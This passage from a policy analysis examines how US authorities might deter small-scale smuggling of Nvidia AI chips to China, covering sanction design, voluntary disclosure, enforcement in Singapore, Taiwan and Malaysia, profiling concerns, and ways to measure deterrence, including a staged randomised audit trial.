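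Suppose 100 brokers each stand to make $300,000. As before, each has $200,000 of other wealth and would pay $20,000 to avoid a month in prison. The government has $5 million to spend on enforcement. It could fund five full prosecutions at $1 million each, which would take each prosecuted broker's other wealth and bring three years in prison. Or it could impose fifty quick sanctions at $100,000 each, which would take each sanctioned broker's gain and another $50,000 from a deposit or fine.

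| | Five long sentences | Fifty quick sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Each broker's chance of punishment | 5% | 50% |
| Expected profit if punishment takes his gain | $239,000 | $125,000 |
| Expected profit if he has hidden his gain | $254,000 | $275,000 |

The costs are invented, but the result shows that quick sanctions can deter better for the same money if they arrive before the broker has hidden his gain. If they come later, long sentences deter better, because the broker must serve his sentence even if he has hidden the money. Smuggling still pays on average in all four cases, so neither approach would be enough by itself.

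Denial orders also make later prosecutions easier, because a broker who ignores one can hardly claim that he didn't know the next export was illegal. BIS could use quick sanctions for most first offences and save full investigations for organisers and people who keep smuggling after a sanction.

The best-known test of quick, modest punishment is Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement (HOPE), which began in 2004. Judges warned people on probation that every failed drug test or missed appointment would lead to an immediate, short jail stay. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman reported in 2009 on a randomised trial of 493 probationers. After a year, police had arrested 21 percent of those in HOPE for new crimes, compared with 47 percent of those on ordinary probation.

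Later trials did not reproduce this. Pamela Lattimore and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to a HOPE programme or ordinary probation. They reported in 2016 that HOPE had not significantly reduced arrests overall, even though the four sites had largely run the programme as intended. A trial of 400 probationers in Delaware also found no significant benefit.

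Results were better in South Dakota, where people arrested for alcohol-related offences had to take two breath tests a day and went straight to jail for a day or two if they failed. Beau Kilmer and colleagues found in 2013 that repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12 percent and domestic violence arrests by 9 percent in counties that adopted the programme. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes in those counties could explain part of these falls.

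The results may be mixed because Hawaii had been unusually slow to respond to violations, so a faster system had more to improve there. BIS looks more like Hawaii before its programme, since Alan Hao Hsu was buying chips again within weeks of losing a shipment in Atlanta. But these programmes all monitored people whom the courts already knew and could test at any time, while BIS doesn't know who most smugglers are. The evidence applies best to resellers and overseas companies that BIS can check repeatedly.

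BIS has tried something similar with foreign companies. In October 2022 it adopted a policy of putting a company on a warning list if the host government prevented an end-use check for 60 days, and starting the process of adding the company to the Entity List after another 60 days. Under a fixed timetable, a company knows what will happen and when, which it can't know in an open-ended investigation.

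### Whether a small firm gains by confessing

Suppose an honest reseller discovers that a customer has sent his servers to China. BIS's rules treat voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, and deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason to increase it. To count as voluntary, the disclosure has to reach BIS before the government learns of the violation from another source and starts an inquiry. The firm then has 180 days to give a full account, which could easily cost tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees.

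Disclosing a violation to BIS doesn't rule out prosecution. Under the March 2024 policy of the Justice Department's National Security Division, a company can generally expect to avoid prosecution if it reports a possible crime directly to the division, cooperates and fixes the problem. Involvement by senior managers counts against the company.

The first company to benefit was MilliporeSigma, the supplier in the Florida laboratory products case. An employee had helped outsiders deceive the company, but it reported the scheme promptly, and prosecutors declined to charge it in May 2024. A small reseller with one dishonest salesman could benefit in the same way.

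The owner of a shell company gains almost nothing by reporting it, because the policy doesn't protect individuals and he is the senior management, so he would be confessing to his own crime. His realistic option is a cooperation agreement, which may shorten his sentence but requires him to plead guilty and, if prosecutors ask, to testify.

Jonathan Thyng, a helper in the Florida scheme, avoided prison by cooperating. He ordered products and shipped some of them to China, earning $3,000 to $5,000 over two years, according to WUFT's *US says more to be charged in UF-China smuggling plot*. He faced up to five years in prison but got probation and 100 hours of community service. The judge said that with a national security element, the sentence would have been "a lot closer to five years", so a worker in a chip scheme can't count on the same leniency.

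Rewarding cooperation can also favour the more culpable people, since a broker knows the buyers and suppliers while a packer may know only the warehouse. US antitrust law reduces this problem by offering immunity to the first cartel member that confesses, unless it forced others to take part. Prosecutors could make a similar offer to the first minor participant who reports a chip smuggling scheme before agents find it.

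Even distrust of one's partners would then deter smuggling. If each of a broker's three partners had a 10 percent chance of confessing in a given year, the chance of at least one confession would be 27 percent, near the top of the 5 to 29 percent range for small actors' overall risk. The offer would have to be reliable, though, because few people will confess if the reward depends on a prosecutor's discretion.

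### Enforcement outside the United States

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to its Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its prosecutors instead use fraud law, accusing people linked to the Aperia group of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers. Because the alleged crime is lying to the supplier, prosecutors may not need to prove that the chips reached China.

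Singapore also prosecutes people further down the chain. In November 2026 it brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe over 917 servers that his two companies allegedly acquired from Aperia International, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers came from fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to S$500,000. By then, Singapore had charged five people and six companies.

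The Megaspeed investigation has been less successful. Police took the passport of Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, in June 2025 and returned it eight months later, after concluding that they didn't have enough evidence to charge her over the declarations they were investigating. They gave her a warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. Six other suspects have stayed out of the country since the investigation began. The ministry complains that Supermicro and the US authorities provided little help, perhaps because American prosecutors were then preparing their own case. After BIS listed Megaspeed, Singapore's prime minister said the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

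Taiwanese prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine people charged in Keelung. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that one of the four is an Nvidia manager who allegedly authorised the release of the chips. Prosecutors say that 50 of the 74 servers that reached China went through Indonesia, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Those eight went through a company that some of the defendants had set up in Japan, so prosecutors may need Japanese records to prove that part of the case.

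Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that anyone exporting or transshipping American AI chips would need a permit and would have to give at least 30 days' notice. The rule gives Malaysia its own offence to prosecute, but officials won't catch a smuggler who describes servers as ordinary computer parts unless they inspect the shipment.

Extradition is unreliable. The United States has no extradition treaty with mainland China or Taiwan, and it suspended its agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. Singapore and Malaysia have extradition arrangements with the United States, but generally only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, so American prosecutors would probably have more success in those two countries with a fraud charge than an export charge. A suspect who stays in China is safe from arrest but may have to give up travelling, as Greece's extradition of Dimitrov shows.

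The United States can restrict people's business without arresting them. In 2024, Bureau of Industry and Security officials asked for a temporary denial order against three companies in the United Arab Emirates and two individuals, one of whom controlled two of the companies. The bureau warned that year that foreign companies would face consequences for obstructing end-use checks. Federal law also lets prosecutors recover criminal proceeds held in a foreign bank by taking the same amount from the bank's U.S. account. These measures can hurt a reseller in Kuala Lumpur who needs American products and dollars, but they have little effect on a Shenzhen broker who works through other people's companies.

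### Fairness

Organisers often recruit people who know very little. In the Florida scheme, a student leader said the organisers had deceived her by asking for help finding paid interns through a Chinese student association. She had not been charged when WUFT reported the case. Officials should punish someone like her only if they have evidence that she knew the exports were illegal. Otherwise, a written warning would be fairer, and she could not claim ignorance if she did it again.

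Proportionality is harder to judge when the policy keeps changing. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The H200 was one of the chips in the case. The defendants could argue that the harm can't be very serious if the government allows similar sales. Prosecutors could reply that the government vets licensed buyers, while smugglers may sell to anyone, including the Chinese military. Both arguments have some force, and a judge could reasonably treat H200 smuggling as less serious than Blackwell smuggling.

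Earlier enforcement drives give strong reason to worry about profiling. The Justice Department launched its China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage, but many of the cases came to involve academics who had not disclosed Chinese funding. In 2021 MIT Technology Review identified 148 defendants. Nearly 90 percent were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. The department ended the programme in February 2022, saying it had created a harmful perception of bias.

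In 2021 a Senate committee found that an internal security unit at the Commerce Department had for years targeted employees of Chinese and other Asian descent, often without good evidence. The department closed the unit that year.

Ancestry is also nearly useless as evidence. About five million people of Chinese descent live in the United States. Even if 1,000 of them smuggled chips, an agent who suspected someone for their ancestry alone would be wrong 4,999 times out of 5,000. Profiling would also discourage people from reporting smuggling. The workers in the New York warehouses took instructions in Mandarin, and people like them are often the only ones who can tell BIS what is in the boxes.

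Quick sanctions need more care because they rest on weaker evidence. If one in ten were mistaken, five of the fifty brokers in the earlier example would be honest. A person under a temporary denial order can appeal at any time and should get a decision in about three weeks, but the order stays in force meanwhile and the judge normally holds no hearing. BIS could offer small firms a prompt hearing and pay for losses when it detains goods by mistake. It could also publish how many detentions and denial orders it later reverses, broken down by the nationality and ethnicity of the people affected.

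## Testing whether deterrence works

Arrest counts alone are a poor guide to whether these measures deter smugglers. A rise in arrests can mean either more enforcement or more smuggling, and arrests can stay flat even when enforcement is working. Suppose 200 brokers are active and investigators catch 10 percent of them in a year, making 20 arrests. If investigators then catch 20 percent, but the higher risk scares off half the brokers, they still make 20 arrests because only 100 brokers remain.

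Other measures can help separate more enforcement from more smuggling, though each can also move for unrelated reasons.

| Measure | Movement that would suggest deterrence | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-market premium | Rises while fewer chips reach China | Less lawful supply, or a customs freeze in China |
| Fee that brokers demand | Rises for the same job | Harder routes, or brokers taking a larger share of a growing premium |
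| Random audits of sold chips | Auditors find fewer missing | Better deception, or smugglers buying from sellers nobody audits |
| Suspicious orders that sellers refuse | Sellers refuse more test orders and receive fewer suspicious real ones | Smugglers learning to look honest |
| Time from first shipment to detection | Falls, which should raise the perceived risk | Careless smugglers, lucky tips, or a sample with too many recent cases |

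### Black-market prices

The price of smuggled chips in China rises when smugglers quit, because fewer chips arrive. It also rises when Chinese companies want more chips, but in that case more chips arrive. A price increase is therefore little evidence of deterrence without some measure of quantity.

TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, puts the price of a B300 server around the end of 2025 at 4 million yuan (about $570,000), close to the US price. By June 2026, black-market prices had more than doubled, and in November sellers were asking for five to six times the US price. Prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment during the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that enforcement raised prices.

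Trade statistics suggest a different explanation, which is that demand grew. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, finds at least $11 billion of apparent AI server trade for 2026 in public records, much of it imported directly into China. The average value of servers from Indonesia and Malaysia rose steeply that year and is now $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers cost. China was therefore probably getting more restricted hardware at higher prices, as we would expect if demand had grown. This isn't certain, because higher prices alone would also raise the value of the trade.

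China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. This gap is weaker evidence of smuggling than it looks, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. Lawful servers that travel through Malaysia therefore add to the gap, so it can grow when goods take a less direct route, even if the quantity stays the same.

In a 2004 study of tax evasion, Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. They found that a tax rate one percentage point higher went with about 3 percent more evasion. Comparing gaps across products is better than looking at a single gap because it removes the discrepancies that affect all trade. A similar test for chip smuggling would compare the gap for AI servers with the gap for ordinary ones, but customs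 codes currently put both in the same category.

The November rule on rented computing power makes prices even harder to interpret. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that the dealer GPU Mart attributes a surge in B300 sales to the rule. According to Nanos and colleagues, data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. These sales could lower what smugglers pay abroad, while Chinese companies that can no longer rent could bid up prices in China. Both changes would widen the premium even if smugglers were no more deterred than before.

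### What drug prices have shown

Economists have tried for decades to judge drug enforcement by drug prices. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued in *Risks and Prices* (1986) that dealers want compensation for the risk of prison and violence, so tougher enforcement should raise prices much as a tax would.

The long-run record of drug enforcement is discouraging. Dan Werb and colleagues reported in 2013 that US prices of heroin, cocaine and cannabis, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell by at least 80 percent between 1990 and 2007, despite heavy spending on enforcement. Prices might have fallen further without it. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated in 2004 that harsher punishment since 1985 had made cocaine 5 to 15 percent more expensive than it would otherwise have been. That is a small effect, given that the number of drug prisoners rose fifteenfold between 1980 and 2000. Harold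 Pollack and Reuter reviewed the research in 2014 and found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest or seizure raises prices once a drug is already illegal.

The effects of sudden shocks are easier to see. In 1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found that the drug's price roughly tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and related hospital admissions halved. The price returned to normal within four months, and most of the other effects had largely faded within 18 months. Someone evaluating the crackdown after three months would have judged it a major success. Chip smugglers can't make their own chips, so a lost supplier may be harder to replace, but it would still be wise to measure the effects of a crackdown for at least 18 months.

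Price data can also be unreliable. In 2001 Joel Horowitz examined the US government's main database of drug prices and found that two agencies buying cocaine in Washington, DC, recorded different price patterns. He concluded that the data weren't suitable for analysing the market. Chip prices are easier to compare in one way, because two B300 servers are much more alike than two grams of cocaine. But most published chip prices are asking prices that sellers gave to journalists.

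Records of completed purchases would be a better measure than arrests, because an American crackdown directly changes the number of arrests but not the number of purchase records. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each. However, the sample is tiny, the chips were bundled into larger contracts, and Chinese institutions could stop publishing such records.

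### Brokers' fees

A broker's fee should respond to enforcement more clearly than the street price does. The broker with $200,000 of savings who faces a year in prison would lose $440,000 in total if convicted. He would need to earn at least $72,000 to accept five shipments with a combined risk of 14 percent, and at least $180,000 if the combined risk were 29 percent.

Doubling the risk therefore multiplies his minimum fee by 2.5. But five shipments of 100 chips cost about $11.5 million, so the increase adds less than 1 percent to their cost. Nobody could detect that in a street price that doubles in six months. Even successful deterrence might barely move the street price until enough brokers quit to make chips scarcer.

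Investigators can learn about brokers' fees from seized messages and cooperating defendants, but both sources come from brokers who were caught. An undercover buyer could instead ask several brokers every three months for a quote on the same imaginary order. The buyer would need to ask for the fee separately from the hardware cost, and to check whether brokers were charging more simply because their customers could afford it.

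Smugglers' fees can also understate the effect of enforcement. Christina Gathmann's 2008 study of the US–Mexico border used surveys of migrants to track these fees. Fees rose only moderately as enforcement grew, but migrants also moved to more remote and dangerous crossings. Similarly, tighter enforcement may not change the fee a chip buyer pays, but the buyer may wait much longer or accept a worse server.

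### Audits, refusals and delays

Random audits are the most direct way to measure whether deterrence works, since they estimate how many chips have gone missing whether or not anyone has been arrested. They miss smugglers who move to sellers outside the audit, so the sample should include every kind of seller. The method also has to stay the same from year to year so that the results can be compared.

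A rising refusal rate on real orders could mean that sellers are screening better or that more smugglers are trying to buy. BIS could distinguish these explanations by sending sellers the same set of fictitious suspicious orders every year. If sellers catch more of those while receiving fewer suspicious real orders, some smugglers have probably stopped trying, though others may just have made their cover stories more convincing.

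Hao Global lost a shipment about three months after its first export, while the alleged ALX scheme ran for almost three years. Comparing detection times by the year schemes began can be misleading, because any scheme that began in 2026 and has already been discovered must have been discovered quickly. Detection will therefore seem to be speeding up even if it isn't. One solution is to compare only schemes discovered within, say, two years of their first shipment, and to wait until all the schemes from a given year have had two years to be discovered. Detection time should be measured to discovery rather than to charges, which can come years later.

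### Where buyers may go instead

Even if small smugglers quit, their customers may get computing power in other ways. Some of these are lawful.

| Alternative | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| A larger intermediary that diverts chips to China | No |
| Smuggling through Europe | No |
| A Chinese-owned company that buys chips and uses them in the United States | Generally yes |
| The same company exporting chips to Southeast Asia | Depends on the date, the country and who owns the recipient |
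| Renting computing power abroad | Yes for small amounts, but larger ones now need a licence |

CBS News reported in November 2026 that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners (*2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, 2026; summarised in Faisal, *CBS Investigation*, 2026). One of them, RiCloud AI, belongs to a firm headquartered in Shenzhen. RiCloud AI became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated, and later agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky.

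The other company, Aivres, used to share the name of its Chinese parent, Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in March 2023. Aivres itself isn't on the blacklist. According to a New York Times analysis that CBS cited, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026) names the recipients of the Blackwell computers as Megaspeed and Aolani, which rent computing power to Chinese companies including Alibaba. The US government has accused neither RiCloud nor Aivres of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

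These companies gave buyers with enough money an alternative to small brokers, but their existence doesn't show that deterrence pushed anyone towards them. Aivres began exporting almost two years before the Supermicro indictment, and RiCloud was also in business by then. A rise in sales by companies like these soon after a crackdown on small smugglers would be evidence of displacement, especially if the new customers had previously bought from those smugglers.

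More Chinese companies could choose to own chips in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that these companies can lawfully build data centres there and use them from abroad. The November rule wouldn't stop a purely domestic purchase.

It has become harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still mapping how Chinese companies lawfully rented chips overseas, so there may be no good baseline. The new licence threshold applies to groups of linked data centres as well as single ones. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality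 of earlier deployments contestable.

The rule already seems to be having an effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule took effect, and that Chinese developers may move their training to China. They would need chips there, so closing a lawful way to train abroad could increase demand for smuggled chips in China.

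### When displacement still counts as success

A buyer who switches routes may still end up with less computing power. Someone with a fixed budget who has to pay 20 percent more per chip gets 17 percent fewer chips. If chips lose half their value every two years, one that arrives three months late is also worth about 8 percent less to the buyer. The European route, with its local assembly, probably both raises the price and delays delivery.

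If smuggling shifts from small brokers to larger intermediaries, that can be an improvement even if the number of smuggled chips stays the same, because a large company is easier to trace and punish. But a large company may also move chips more cheaply than a dozen small brokers did, so officials would have to investigate it.

Deterrence is harder to judge when buyers switch from smuggled chips to rented computing power. The rented chips stay where the US government or a partner can reach them, and a provider can cut off access. But 1,000 rented chips in Malaysia may be as useful for training a model as 1,000 smuggled ones in Shenzhen, so deterrence that succeeds in stopping smuggling could still fail almost completely to limit what Chinese developers can train.

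### A staged trial

The best way to separate a measure's deterrent effect from other changes in the market would be to introduce it at different times for different sellers, chosen at random. BIS could require a randomly chosen half of resellers to take deposits or bonds from new buyers now, and use the other half as a comparison group until they start 18 months later. New export rules and price swings would affect both halves, so a difference between them would be much more likely to come from the requirement.

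BIS would audit a random sample of buyers from both groups in the same way, without warning. To test whether the threat of audits deters smuggling, it could tell one group in advance that its customers face frequent checks, say nothing to the other, and then audit both equally. In a similar study of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that letters threatening an audit made people report more income.

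The number of audits needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

Here *a* is the share of buyers who divert chips without the bonds and *b* is the share with them. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 percent chance of finding one if there is none.

| Diversion rate without bonds | Rate with bonds | Audits per group | Total |
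|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 200 | 400 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 860 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 | 1,800 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,320 | 4,640 |

Detecting a drop in the diversion rate from 10 percent to 5 percent would take about 860 audits. Each audit has to cover a different buyer, because ten chips sold to one shell company are likely to be either all present or all gone.

In practice, the test would need somewhat more than 860 audits. If auditors recognise only 80 percent of diversions, they would see a drop from 8 to 4 percent, so they would need about 1,100 audits. Customers of the same reseller also tend to resemble each other. With ten audited buyers per reseller and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the total rises from 860 to about 1,250, spread over roughly 125 resellers. IAPS's cost estimate implies roughly $3,000 per inspection, so 1,250 audits would cost about $3.7 million. That is also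 more than the number of end-use checks BIS does in a year for all goods, so most audits would have to be video walkthroughs or requests to return a chip.

The trial could mislead if smugglers move to resellers without bonds. Suppose two groups of resellers of equal size each have a diversion rate of 10 percent. Bonds cut the rate in one group to 5 percent, but the smugglers who leave go to the other group and raise its rate to 15 percent. Comparing the groups would suggest that bonds cut diversion by two-thirds, even though total diversion had not changed.

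Bruno Crépon and colleagues dealt with this problem in a 2013 study of job-search assistance in France by varying the share of job seekers who got help across 235 local areas. They found that some of the gains came at the expense of job seekers who didn't get help. BIS could likewise require bonds from a quarter of resellers in some regions and three-quarters in others. If diversion at unbonded resellers is higher where more of their competitors must post bonds, smugglers are switching to the unbonded ones. Comparing whole regions would require more audits, and it would still miss buyers who switch to another country or to rented computing power.

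BIS should also count missing chips per reseller, not just the share of buyers who divert. Bonds might drive away honest start-ups as well as smugglers, leaving the diversion rate unchanged even though fewer chips go missing. If that count doesn't fall either, and the trial was large enough to detect a useful drop, BIS should drop the bonds, because honest resellers would be paying for them with no gain in security.
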